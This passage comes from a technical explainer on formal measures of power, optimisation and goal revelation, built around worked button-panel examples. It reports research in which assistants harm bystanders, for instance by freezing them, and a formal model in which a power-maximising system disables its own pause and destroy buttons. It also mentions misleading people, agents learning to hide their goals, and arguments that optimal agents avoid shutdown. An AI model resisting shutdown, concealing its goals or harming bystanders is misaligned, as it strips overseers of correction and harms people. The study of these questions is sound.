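| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability did not consistently make the assistant more harmful. Being able to freeze the bystander for three steps made a large difference only to the assistant that pursued the user's goal. According to the paper, this assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in its way. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would wander at random, so freezing offered less benefit.

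The bystander lost out in several ways. One assistant, which couldn't pull boxes, stayed on the bystander's goal. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go to that corner.

The result in that last case depends on comparing the assistant with a random one, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Leaving the box alone therefore counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant. The definition also counts any loss, however small. An assistant that was as likely to help bystanders as to harm them would score about 50%, so the 27–56% range for empowerment-maximising assistants shows that harm was common, but not that it was the usual result.

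The method of estimating empowerment also assumes that everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random. It tries each of a person's possible first moves and simulates three steps. An assistant that would keep standing in the gap might move away in these simulations, so the estimate can understate the harm the assistant does.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 layouts where people had to collect a key before reaching their goal. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts, with no significant change in the rest, but it also reduced the number of goals the user reached.

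### Combining several people's power

A plain sum treats a bit of power as equally valuable whoever has it, so it would accept one person's total loss in exchange for a slightly larger gain to someone else. Heitzig and Potham want their AI system to refuse such exchanges. They combine individual power I across people as follows:

aggregate power = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × I)

The exponent ξ sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. Each person's term in the sum shrinks as their power grows, so the least powerful people contribute the most. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1 bit. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the aggregate is 0.68 bits, and if one has 4 and the other has 0, it is −0.09 bits.

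As with individual power, the formula follows from axioms. Most are familiar, such as treating everyone alike and counting a transfer of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one as an improvement. A less familiar axiom requires that adding an infinitely powerful person leave the measure unchanged, which keeps it focused on people who lack power.

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit of power each, their aggregate power is zero. If one of them loses that bit, the aggregate stays below zero however powerful the other becomes. Losses are easier to offset when people have more power. If someone with many options loses one, giving two more to an equally powerful person makes up for it, as does giving five more to someone with twice as many options.

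The protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people who have 1 bit each, taking one person's last choice raises the aggregate if the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. In general, no gain to *k* others can offset the loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Preventing gains to a million others from outweighing the loss of one person's last bit would therefore require a ξ of about 20, and the measure would then depend almost entirely on the power of the worst-off.

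The formula also makes aggregate power fall whenever someone with finite power joins the population, however well off they are, because each extra person adds a positive term to the sum. This problem doesn't arise in Heitzig and Potham's model, which has a fixed set of people, but they expect questions of population ethics in larger settings.

The measure of long-term power combines present power across different times and possible futures in similar ways, so that a gain at one time can't easily make up for a loss at another. The AI system favours actions that lead to more long-term power, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, in case the measure misses something important.

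### What such a system would do

Besides limiting menus and asking for confirmation, Heitzig and Potham's system would make binding promises. For instance, it would label its buttons and then do what the labels describe. A person who knows how the system will react can plan better, and the system loses nothing by promising what it would have done anyway.

The 2025 version also describes training a simulated robot in a small grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The grid had only one person, so the experiment didn't test how the system would divide power between people.

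Their predictions for groups are mostly informal. They expect the system to divide resources equally unless power rises very steeply with resources, and to be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. The system might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate, and it could become more powerful than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand.

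They formally model whether the system would let someone switch it off. The system can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button gives the person an extra choice, which adds 1 bit to their power, but a paused or destroyed system can't help them. In one example, the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system disables the destroy button unless destruction is very unlikely. It enables the pause button only if the person would press it less than about one time in eleven.

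A system that considers itself very useful therefore has a reason to prevent people from pausing it. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the system would prevent a pause only when doing so increased aggregate human power. But if its model of the world overstated how much people gain from its help, it could disable the pause button when they most needed it.

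## How much did an agent actually steer what happened?

An AI system that can disable its own pause button has the same power over the button whether or not it ever does so. Measuring how much an agent *did* steer what happened also requires knowing what it was trying to achieve and what would have happened otherwise.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, combined the two in a single number. One ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one that happened:

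optimisation power = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one / number of all outcomes)

An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, where 2/8 is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one it got. Each further bit halves that share. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, and the worst outcome scores zero.

Counting gives every outcome equal weight. If some outcomes are likelier than others, one can weight them by a default distribution, meaning the probabilities that would hold without the agent's efforts:

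optimisation power of outcome *x* = −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*

A score of 2 bits then means the default had a one-in-four chance of doing as well. *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) also scores actions, by averaging the optimisation power of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

### Telling steering from luck

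Suppose the user of the two-button panel wants the red lamp, presses the red button, and gets the red lamp. If the default is a coin toss between the buttons, the red lamp lights half the time by default on both the reliable panel and the random panel. The user therefore scores 1 bit on both, even though the result on the random panel is pure luck.

Averaging over many presses helps, especially if one also works out the average for the other button. Yudkowsky suggests another remedy for cases where one knows what each plan would probably lead to, which is to rank the plans by their expected results and find the share that are at least as good as the plan chosen.

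| Wiring | Score when the red lamp lights | Average score from pressing red | Average score from pressing blue | Score of the plan "press red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Random | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A user of the random panel averages half a bit without steering anything, because good outcomes score 1 bit and bad ones score zero. So a positive average isn't a sign of steering. The difference between the average scores for pressing red and pressing blue is a better sign. On these panels, it equals the change in the probability of a red lamp from pressing red instead of blue. Rating the plan also removes luck, but it gives the noisy and reliable panels the same score, since pressing red is the better of two plans on both.

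Repetition also helps if a whole series of presses is treated as a single outcome. Series of ten presses can be ranked by how many red lamps they produce. Ten red lamps score 10 bits, nine score 6.54, and five, the average on the random panel, score 0.68. The random panel produces ten red lamps by luck only once in 1,024 series on average. But if a thousand people try it, one of them will probably get ten, and anyone who hears only about that person will see 10 bits of apparent skill.

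A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score uses the default probability of doing at least this well, whereas evidence for steering depends on how likely the exact result is with and without steering. Seven red lamps in ten presses score 2.54 bits. But exactly seven is about twice as likely on the random panel (11.7%) as on the noisy one (5.7%). If the panel must be one of these two, the result is evidence against control, despite the positive score.

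Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, compares probabilities instead of scoring single outcomes. One picks a set of futures that are rare by default and also "valid", meaning acceptable by the standards of the field, such as grammatical sentences or viable organisms. The measure is then

lift = (probability with the agent − default probability) / default probability

If the target is ten red lamps in a row, lift is 1,023 on the reliable panel, 356 on the noisy one, and zero on the random one, even if all ten lamps happen to come up red.

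Chattopadhyay also proves that an agent's ability to predict limits the lift it can find by simulating the world and its own actions in it. For example, if no action can make a future more than 100 times as likely, and the simulation identifies only 30% of the target futures (weighted by their default probability), lift can't exceed 99 × 0.3 = 29.7. But the proof assumes that futures the simulation misses become no more likely than they were by default. That assumption excludes accidental steering, such as when the visitor leaned on the reliable panel, so the theorem doesn't show that every agent that steers must predict well.

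### Utilities instead of rankings

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a lottery gives prizes worth 0, 3 and 4 points with equal probability. One agent guarantees the 3-point prize. Another replaces the lottery with a coin toss between 4 points and 0. The first agent raises the expected prize from 2.33 points to 3, and the second lowers it to 2. Yet Yudkowsky's measure gives the first agent 0.585 bits and the second an average of 0.792, because it gives the best prize a high score and subtracts nothing for the worst.

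*Optimisation Measures* discusses a version that uses utilities. It is the share of the default's expected utility, above that of the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as *x*:

−log₂ [sum over outcomes *y* at least as good as *x* of p(*y*)(u(*y*) − u(worst)) / the same sum over all outcomes]

Here p is the default distribution and u is utility. This version still ranks the agents the wrong way round. The 3-point prize scores zero because the only prize below it adds nothing to either sum.

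Scott Garrabrant's proposal does better. It starts by measuring disturbance, without reference to goals, as how far a probability distribution has moved from the default. An agent that raises expected utility gets a score equal to the smallest disturbance that would have raised it as much, so a larger disturbance with the same gain doesn't raise the score. An agent that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to the default's level.

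Garrabrant measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an improvement, this is the average of log₂(default probability / new probability) over the default outcomes. In the lottery, the least disturbing way to reach an expected prize of 3 points is to give the prizes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The disturbance is then (log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂ ⅔)/3 = 0.138 bits.

| | 3 points for certain | Coin toss between 4 and 0 |
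|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (default 2.33) | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's measure | 0.585 bits | 0.792 bits |
| Version with utilities | 0 bits | 0.404 bits |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0.138 bits | −0.020 bits |

Another fault of the version with utilities is that adding an outcome that never happens can change the score. In this lottery, adding an impossible prize of −1,000 points raises the score for winning 4 points from 0.807 to 1.583 bits, almost what Yudkowsky's measure gives. Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that a sufficiently terrible outcome would make the score arbitrarily small. Here the score rises instead, but their objection holds because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all.

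They hoped to find a measure that would do for optimisation what Claude Shannon's entropy did for information, and listed six properties it should have. It should change smoothly and not depend on the units or the zero point of the utility scale. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same and higher when expected utility is higher. The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its outcomes. They proved that any measure with all six properties is just the gain in expected utility on some scale. This result doesn't apply to Garrabrant's measure, which lacks the averaging property.

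A commenter questioned whether the score should rise with expected utility. For someone who wants money, getting away with an armed robbery may be harder than getting a menial job but bring in less, and the commenter asked why the robbery should count as less optimisation. One reply was that people may want to give credit only for *useful* steering. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't track difficulty either. Reaching the top of a single hill and finding the highest of many peaks get the same score if a random choice would be equally unlikely to do as well. Yudkowsky answered that a problem one search method can't solve may be trivial for another.

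*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) instead starts with an amount of power and defines how it changes the probabilities. An optimiser with zero power leaves the default unchanged, and as power grows, probability concentrates on the most valued states. A Boltzmann optimiser with power *k* multiplies each state's default probability by e^(*k* × value) and rescales the results. If the red lamp is worth 1 and the blue lamp 0, the random panel corresponds to *k* = 0, the noisy panel to *k* = 2.2, and the reliable panel to infinite *k*. But if the values were doubled, half the *k* would produce the same probabilities. The paper also allows an optimiser that moves all the probability to a best state as soon as its power exceeds zero, so the same amount of power can have very different effects in different optimisers.

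### What would have happened otherwise?

The default can matter more than anything the agent did. Suppose the user of the reliable panel wants the red lamp and gets it. The same press can have any of these scores:

| Default | Default probability of the red lamp | Optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| This user's own habit of always pressing red | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss between the buttons | 0.5 | 1 |
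| The previous user, who pressed red once in a hundred times | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| Nobody presses anything | 0 | Infinite |

An agent's usual behavior makes a poor default, because an agent that gets its way more reliably would then score lower. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, thinks there isn't always an objective choice of default. In one example, space probes land on a foggy planet covered in craters, so they roll a long way and gather in clusters. The clusters are very improbable and score many bits for someone who expected the probes to stay where they landed, but someone who knew about the craters would have expected them. For a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, one could treat every position in the surrounding space as equally likely, or only the orbits the rocket could reach with its fuel.

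People often use their own abilities as the default without noticing. They hardly think of a solution that seems obvious to them as an achievement, even though it may be far beyond a chimpanzee. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave this as one reason people said AI had made no progress.

Removing the agent from the default is hard. Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive, but not which turns the friend will take. Suppose there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route leads to the airport. If the default is a driver who turns at random, arriving scores 10 × log₂ 3 = 15.8 bits. Abram Demski, whom a commenter on *Optimisation Measures* quotes, calls such a default "rather artificial". Yudkowsky believes that the friend will get there by whichever route they choose, so to use this default he has to forget the friend's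 competence while keeping everything else he knows. That requires him to already know which part of the world is the agent. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, tries to avoid depending on an observer's beliefs. Here optimisation means reducing the entropy of one part of the world. The laws of physics don't allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy has to go somewhere. A visitor who turns down all four switches in the locked cabinet removes 4 bits of entropy from them, and can pay for this in three ways:

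- by releasing waste heat into the surroundings;
- by recording the original settings, which fills 4 bits of memory;
- by using a copy of the settings that the visitor already has, which adds no entropy anywhere.

In the last case, the visitor's earlier knowledge pays for the control.

Ordinary entropy still depends on someone's probabilities, so Daniel C replaces it with the length of the shortest computer program that prints an exact description of the state. A million switches that all point down need only a short program, while a million in a jumble usually need a very long one. The length depends slightly on the choice of computer, but not on what anyone believes. This removes the default, but no general method can calculate the shortest program. Its length also has nothing to do with preferences, so turning every switch up would score about the same as turning every switch down, whichever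 the visitor wanted.

### Targets chosen after the fact

Any particular sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has about a one in a billion chance of occurring. Someone who sees the result and then claims that the coin preferred that sequence to all others can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation power. The same method works for any process, because one can always choose a ranking afterwards that puts the actual outcome first.

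The simplest remedy is to fix the ranking before looking at what happened. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) makes a similar point about biology. It argues that the long-standing and tempting idea that evolution makes everything as good as possible becomes a quantitative theory only once researchers define precisely what an organism optimises. Its example of success is vision, where the eye's ability to count individual photons leaves very little room for improvement.

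Often nobody has stated a ranking in advance, and one has to infer it from behaviour. Yudkowsky proposes subtracting the number of bits needed to state the inferred target from the number needed to write out the outcome in full, which is 30 for the 30 tosses. If all 30 are heads and the target "all heads" takes 5 bits to state, the difference is 25 bits. If the target is a jumbled string that has to be copied out, the difference is zero. The number of bits needed to state a target depends on the language used, so one has to fix the language in advance. Otherwise someone could invent a language with a very short word for the jumbled string. One can also use the first ten tosses to guess the target and the other twenty to test the guess.

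Even a large saving doesn't show that a coin has a goal, since "the coin always lands heads" is an equally short description. Describing something by its target is useful when its steps are hard to predict but its result is easy to predict. *Optimization*, an encyclopaedia entry on the forum LessWrong that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, gives the example of playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. Most people can't predict Carlsen's next move but can predict that he will win. By contrast, one can predict the path of a ball on a rugged mountain from the slope beneath it, but someone who assumes the ball is trying to reach the bottom won't foresee that it gets stuck in a pit.

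### Recovering from disturbances

Another way to test a supposed target is to interfere and see whether the system still reaches it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate *x* and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2). Starting from 1, it moves to 1.004 and eventually reaches 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint writes that any starting number will do, but starting from −1 leads to −1.414 instead.

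Billiard balls fail the test, even if we call the positions where they come to rest their target, because moving one ball while they are rolling would make them stop somewhere else. The test also deals with Daniel Filan's puzzle about a bottle cap. The cap keeps water inside a bottle, which is a tiny part of all the places the water could otherwise go, so a measure based on improbability might count the cap as an optimiser. Flint replies that the water was inside to begin with, and that a drop placed outside would not return.

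A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing one bit in its memory might disable it or reverse its goal. Flint considers how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, but doesn't combine the two into one score.

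Some researchers doubt that a rolling ball should count as an optimiser. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from the research group Dovetail, reports that optimising systems still have no accepted formal definition. It counts simple cases like the ball as optimisers but treats agents as the more interesting kind.

Flint's test applies to a whole system, not to an agent within it. The fixed panel reaches the same outcome even when the user's choice changes, but the user contributes nothing. Flint thinks we can't generally single out the part of a system that does the optimising. A person needs a liver to earn money, but Flint compares asking whether the liver is the optimiser to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

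We can still test the user's contribution by disturbing the panel instead of the user's choice. Suppose two people each want the red lamp, and both press red ten times on the reliable panel, so their records are identical. The electrician then swaps the wires without telling them. One person sees a blue lamp, tries the other button, and gets red from then on. The other keeps pressing red and gets blue every time.

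## Does a powerful agent's behaviour reveal its goal?

When the electrician swapped the wires, we knew that both users wanted the red lamp, but an onlooker usually has to infer what someone wants from what happens. Power seems to make this easier, because a user who can light either lamp will light the one they want, while the user of the fixed panel gets the red lamp regardless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues developed this idea into theorems relating empowerment and individual power to what an onlooker could learn about a person's goal. They also showed that a person can have high empowerment while their goal stays completely hidden, and that a goal can be obvious even if the person never attains it.

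They define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal an agent pursues and the trajectory, which is the sequence of states that results:

goal revelation = H(goal) − H(goal | trajectory)

The first term is the onlooker's uncertainty about the goal before watching the agent, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, a prior (the probability of each goal before anyone acts), and a model of what the agent would do to pursue each goal. With *N* equally likely goals, goal revelation can't exceed log₂ *N*.

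Suppose the user of the two-button panel is equally likely to want the red lamp or the blue one, and the onlooker sees only the lamps. On the reliable panel, the lamp shows which colour the user wants, so goal revelation is 1 bit. On the fixed and random panels, goal revelation is zero. On the noisy panel, the lamp matches the user's wish nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so goal revelation is 0.531 bits. A user who presses red regardless of which lamp they want reveals nothing on any panel, because their behaviour doesn't depend on their goal.

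### A chain of inequalities

Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the actions carry ≤ empowerment

The third quantity is the directed information from the agent's actions to the states that follow, given how the agent actually behaves across its possible goals. Individual power is often larger than empowerment, so it must be converted into a lower bound before it can be the first quantity.

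To find this bound, imagine an onlooker who guesses that the agent wanted whatever it attained. If no trajectory can satisfy two goals, this rule never gives two answers, and when the agent attains nothing, the onlooker can name some fixed goal. The guess is then right at least as often as the agent succeeds. For an agent that attains each of four goals 90% of the time, the onlooker is wrong at most 10% of the time. Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s, converts an error rate *e* into a limit on uncertainty:

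remaining uncertainty ≤ h(*e*) + *e* × log₂(*N* − 1)

Here h(*e*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. Someone could remove the onlooker's remaining uncertainty in two steps, by saying whether the guess was right and, if not, which of the other *N* − 1 goals is the true one. Each term is the most information that the corresponding step can require on average. With four goals and an error rate of 0.1, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.469 + 0.1 × 1.585 = 0.627 bits. The onlooker started with 2 bits of uncertainty, so goal revelation is at least 1.373 bits.

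Individual power affects the floor because the agent's average success rate is at least 2^(individual power)/*N*. The success rate equals this value when the reliability exponent is 1 and there is no discount for delay. A higher exponent lowers the guaranteed success rate without changing the agent's behaviour. With an exponent of 2, the success rate in this example counts as 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the floor drops to 0.997 bits. If the guaranteed success rate is no better than random guessing, the floor is zero.

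The second inequality holds because a goal can reach the world only through actions. The environment responds to what the agent does, not to what it wants. It is tempting to conclude at once that information can only be lost on the way from goal to actions to trajectory, but this argument fails if the agent reacts to what it sees. Suppose the user of the random panel nods if the lamp has the colour they wanted. The nod alone reveals nothing about the goal, and neither does the lamp, but together they reveal it completely. So the actions don't account for every connection between goal and trajectory. Directed information avoids the problem by counting only the flow from actions to later states, which excludes the nod. It splits exactly into two parts:

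information the actions carry = goal revelation + information in the actions that the goal does not explain

The last part can't be negative, which proves the inequality. Suppose a user of the reliable panel presses the wrong button one time in five. The lamp always shows which button the user pressed, so the actions carry 1 bit. Only 0.278 bits of this concern the goal, and the other 0.722 come from the slips. This extra part is zero if the agent's goal and situation fully determine what it does.

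The third inequality holds because empowerment is the most information that any way of choosing actions can carry. The agent's actual behaviour is one of those ways, so it can't carry more.

The table shows all four quantities in bits, with a reliability exponent of 1. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the user presses the button most likely to light the lamp they want.

| Panel and user | Floor | Goal revelation | Information the actions carry | Empowerment |
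|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable, user slips one time in five | 0.278 | 0.278 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable, user always presses red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Worn contact on the blue button | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.322 |
| Swapped, user trusts the labels | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the panel with the worn contact, the blue button works only half the time. This user presses both buttons equally often, so the actions carry slightly less information than the maximum, which the user would reach by pressing blue 40% of the time.

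### Power over things nobody wants

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Empowerment can be high when goal revelation is zero, as with the assistant that could give a person either a board of seven switches or access to four goals.

In the formal version, each goal is to enter one of four rooms, which stay locked while the switches work. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable trajectories over three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. But someone who wants to enter a room keeps trying a locked door. This changes nothing, whichever room they want, so goal revelation is zero.

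With open rooms, the person can enter one of the four at the first, second or third step, or enter none. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits. Someone who wants a particular room walks straight in, so goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. An assistant that maximises empowerment would still choose the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it would do so whenever there are more switches than goals, and that the difference in empowerment grows with time. Over 100 steps, empowerment is 300 bits with the switches and 8.65 bits with the rooms.

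They expect real environments to have many such irrelevant switches, because human goals are coarse. For example, people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies.

The person could use the board to signal, for instance by flipping the third switch to show that they want the third room. Goal revelation would then rise to 2 bits, but the doors would still be locked.

### Revealing a goal without attaining it

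A second example shows that goal revelation doesn't imply success. An interface offers two results and delivers the one the user wants 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails, in the same way for both goals. An onlooker can infer the goal from a result but not from a failure, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone scrambles the interface, so that asking for either result delivers the other. An onlooker who knows this can still infer the goal from any result, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the user never gets what they want and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

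Before the scrambling, the floor is well below 0.9 because it depends only on the success rate, not on what failures look like. The noisy panel also succeeds 90% of the time, but when it fails, it lights the wrong lamp and misleads the onlooker. Its goal revelation is 0.531 bits, exactly the floor.

The swapped panel is a scrambled interface for a user who trusts its labels, and that user always gets the wrong lamp. Goal revelation is still 1 bit, the same as for a user who knows the wiring and always succeeds. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors prove that no calculation based on goal revelation alone can guarantee any level of success, because swapping the goals' labels leaves goal revelation unchanged and can reduce every capability to zero.

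Interface designers had already faced a version of this problem. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to improve devices such as prosthetic limbs without knowing what the user was trying to do. They noted that randomly rearranging a keyboard's keys doesn't change how much information passes from key presses to letters. They therefore assumed that people give more erratic commands through an unintuitive interface, and scored interfaces by the mutual information between the command and the states before and after it, taken together. In 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, playing games and controlling simulated robots, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with task success.

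The remedy works only if a bad interface makes people erratic. Someone who uses the swapped panel once and trusts the labels presses the wrong button without hesitating, so the score would be the same as on the reliable panel. With repeated use, they would probably notice the problem and either learn the wiring or start pressing buttons at random.

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, exclude scrambling by assuming that agents are consistent, meaning that an agent is at least as likely to attain a goal when it pursues that goal as when it pursues any other. The user who trusts the labels on the swapped panel is not consistent, because they get the red lamp only when they want the blue one. For consistent agents, the success rate also sets an upper limit on goal revelation. If there are two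 possible outcomes, each a goal, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, goal revelation must be between 0.531 and 0.8 bits. Conversely, a consistent agent that reveals 0.8 bits must succeed at least 90% of the time.

The paper also defines goal sensitivity, which is how much more often an agent attains a goal when it pursues that goal than when it pursues one picked at random. It is 0.5 on the reliable panel, 0.4 on the noisy one, zero on the fixed and random ones, and −0.5 for the user misled by the labels. Goal sensitivity therefore detects the scrambling that goal revelation misses, but calculating it requires knowing which goal the agent was pursuing each time.

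### Two reasons a goal stays hidden

An agent's goal can be hard to identify because different goals lead to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing, or because different behaviours lead to the same trajectory, which they call ambiguity. Aliasing and ambiguity add up exactly to the remaining uncertainty about the goal.

Suppose a user of the noisy panel has one of four equally likely goals: that the red lamp lights, that any lamp lights, that the blue lamp lights, or that the red lamp stays off. A user with the first goal presses red, as does a user with the second, out of habit. A user with either of the other goals presses blue. The onlooker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of these, 1 bit is lost to aliasing, because even someone who saw the button pressed couldn't tell which of two goals the user had. Another 0.469 bits are lost to ambiguity,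 because the lamp doesn't always show which button the user pressed. The onlooker learns the remaining 0.531 bits, which are the goal revelation.

Better wiring or a view of the buttons would remove the ambiguity but not the aliasing. To reduce aliasing, the onlooker needs a situation where the goals lead to different actions. If the red button visibly broke, for example, someone who only wanted some light would press blue.

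Aliasing, where different goals produce the same behaviour, matters especially for agents that gather power first and use it later. Turner and colleagues argued that for a wide range of goals, it is optimal to keep options open and avoid being switched off. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour at first, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal from that stage, however competent the agent is. The observer might see that the agent is becoming powerful without learning what it wants the power for.

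The length of the observation matters for the same reason. Researchers who design environments to make goals easy to recognise use a measure called worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take without revealing its goal. If two doors stand at the end of a 20-step corridor, a person takes the same first 20 steps whichever door they are heading for. Goal revelation is zero over 15 steps and 1 bit over 25. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the measure to agents that don't plan perfectly, such as people who give too much weight to immediate rewards. They may take different paths from a perfect planner, so their goals may show earlier or later.

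Agents can also learn to hide their goals. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent, Alice, to play a game whose goal she knew. She then met a second agent, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her. Alice's reward included a multiple of the information that her actions or positions gave about the goal. She learned to signal the goal when the multiple was positive and to hide it when the multiple was negative. In two simple games, Bob earned more when Alice had learned to signal and less when she had learned to hide. If Alice's actions give no information about the goal, nobody who sees only those actions can guess it better than chance. Even if they give a lot, Bob may lack the computing power to infer the goal from them.

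The floor limits how far an agent can hide a goal and still attain it. Suppose an agent has one of two incompatible goals and attains it 90% of the time. By the end, its behaviour must reveal at least 0.531 bits about which goal it has. But the agent can wait until the last step to reveal this, when it may be too late for an onlooker to respond.

### How the measures compare in random environments

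The switches and the scrambled interface are extreme cases. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors also tested how closely the measures agree in more ordinary cases, using the same 50,000 random situations in which they compared individual power with empowerment. These situations come from 1,000 environments with 50 states each, and the five possible outcomes in each state are also the five possible goals.

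The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The onlooker began with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so most of it remained. Chance in the environment (ambiguity) accounted for 1.687 bits of the remainder. Shared behaviour (aliasing) accounted for only 0.138 bits, although two or more goals led to the same action in about a third of the states.

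Empowerment and goal revelation ranked about 88% of pairs of states in the same order, and goal revelation and the floor about 81%. The same state ranked highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these rates with a coin flip, but two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. When the top states differed, each usually still ranked high on the other measure. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment.

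These conditions favour agreement between empowerment and goal revelation, because they include nothing like the board of useless switches and no scrambled results. Adding either could remove the agreement entirely. Agreement also fell as the environments grew, from a rank correlation of 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

### A floor from interaction logs

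The first floor is hard to apply to a system in use because it depends on how well people would do at goals they may never have pursued, which a log doesn't record. It also requires mutually exclusive goals. When a trajectory can pass through several goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first one reached, so someone who crosses the kitchen on the way to the garden counts as having reached the kitchen but not the garden.

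They therefore derive a second floor that allows overlapping goals and needs only two averages. P is the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they are pursuing. Q is the share of all the listed goals that an average session satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them. Then

goal revelation ≥ P × log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

P is the rate at which sessions satisfy their own users' goals, and Q is the average rate after shuffling those goals among the sessions. If goals had no connection with what happened, shuffling would make no difference. The formula measures the difference between P and Q in bits. It can't overstate goal revelation, because it only uses whether each session satisfies the goal paired with it.

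Suppose an AI assistant handles eight kinds of request, users get what they want in 80% of sessions, and an average session satisfies 1.6 of the eight goals. Q is then 1.6/8 = 0.2, and the floor is 0.8 × log₂ 4 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.25 = 1.2 bits, out of a possible 3. If success fell to 60% and Q stayed the same, the floor would drop to 0.55 bits. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors suggest tracking the floor to see whether the users of a deployed system are gradually losing power.

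A fall in the floor doesn't prove that goal revelation fell, because the floor is only a minimum. The formula also gives a positive result when users do *worse* than chance. If nobody in the example ever got what they wanted, the floor would be 0.32 bits, because a system that reliably avoids a user's goal also reveals that goal. Anyone monitoring users' power should check that P is above Q before treating a high floor as a good sign.

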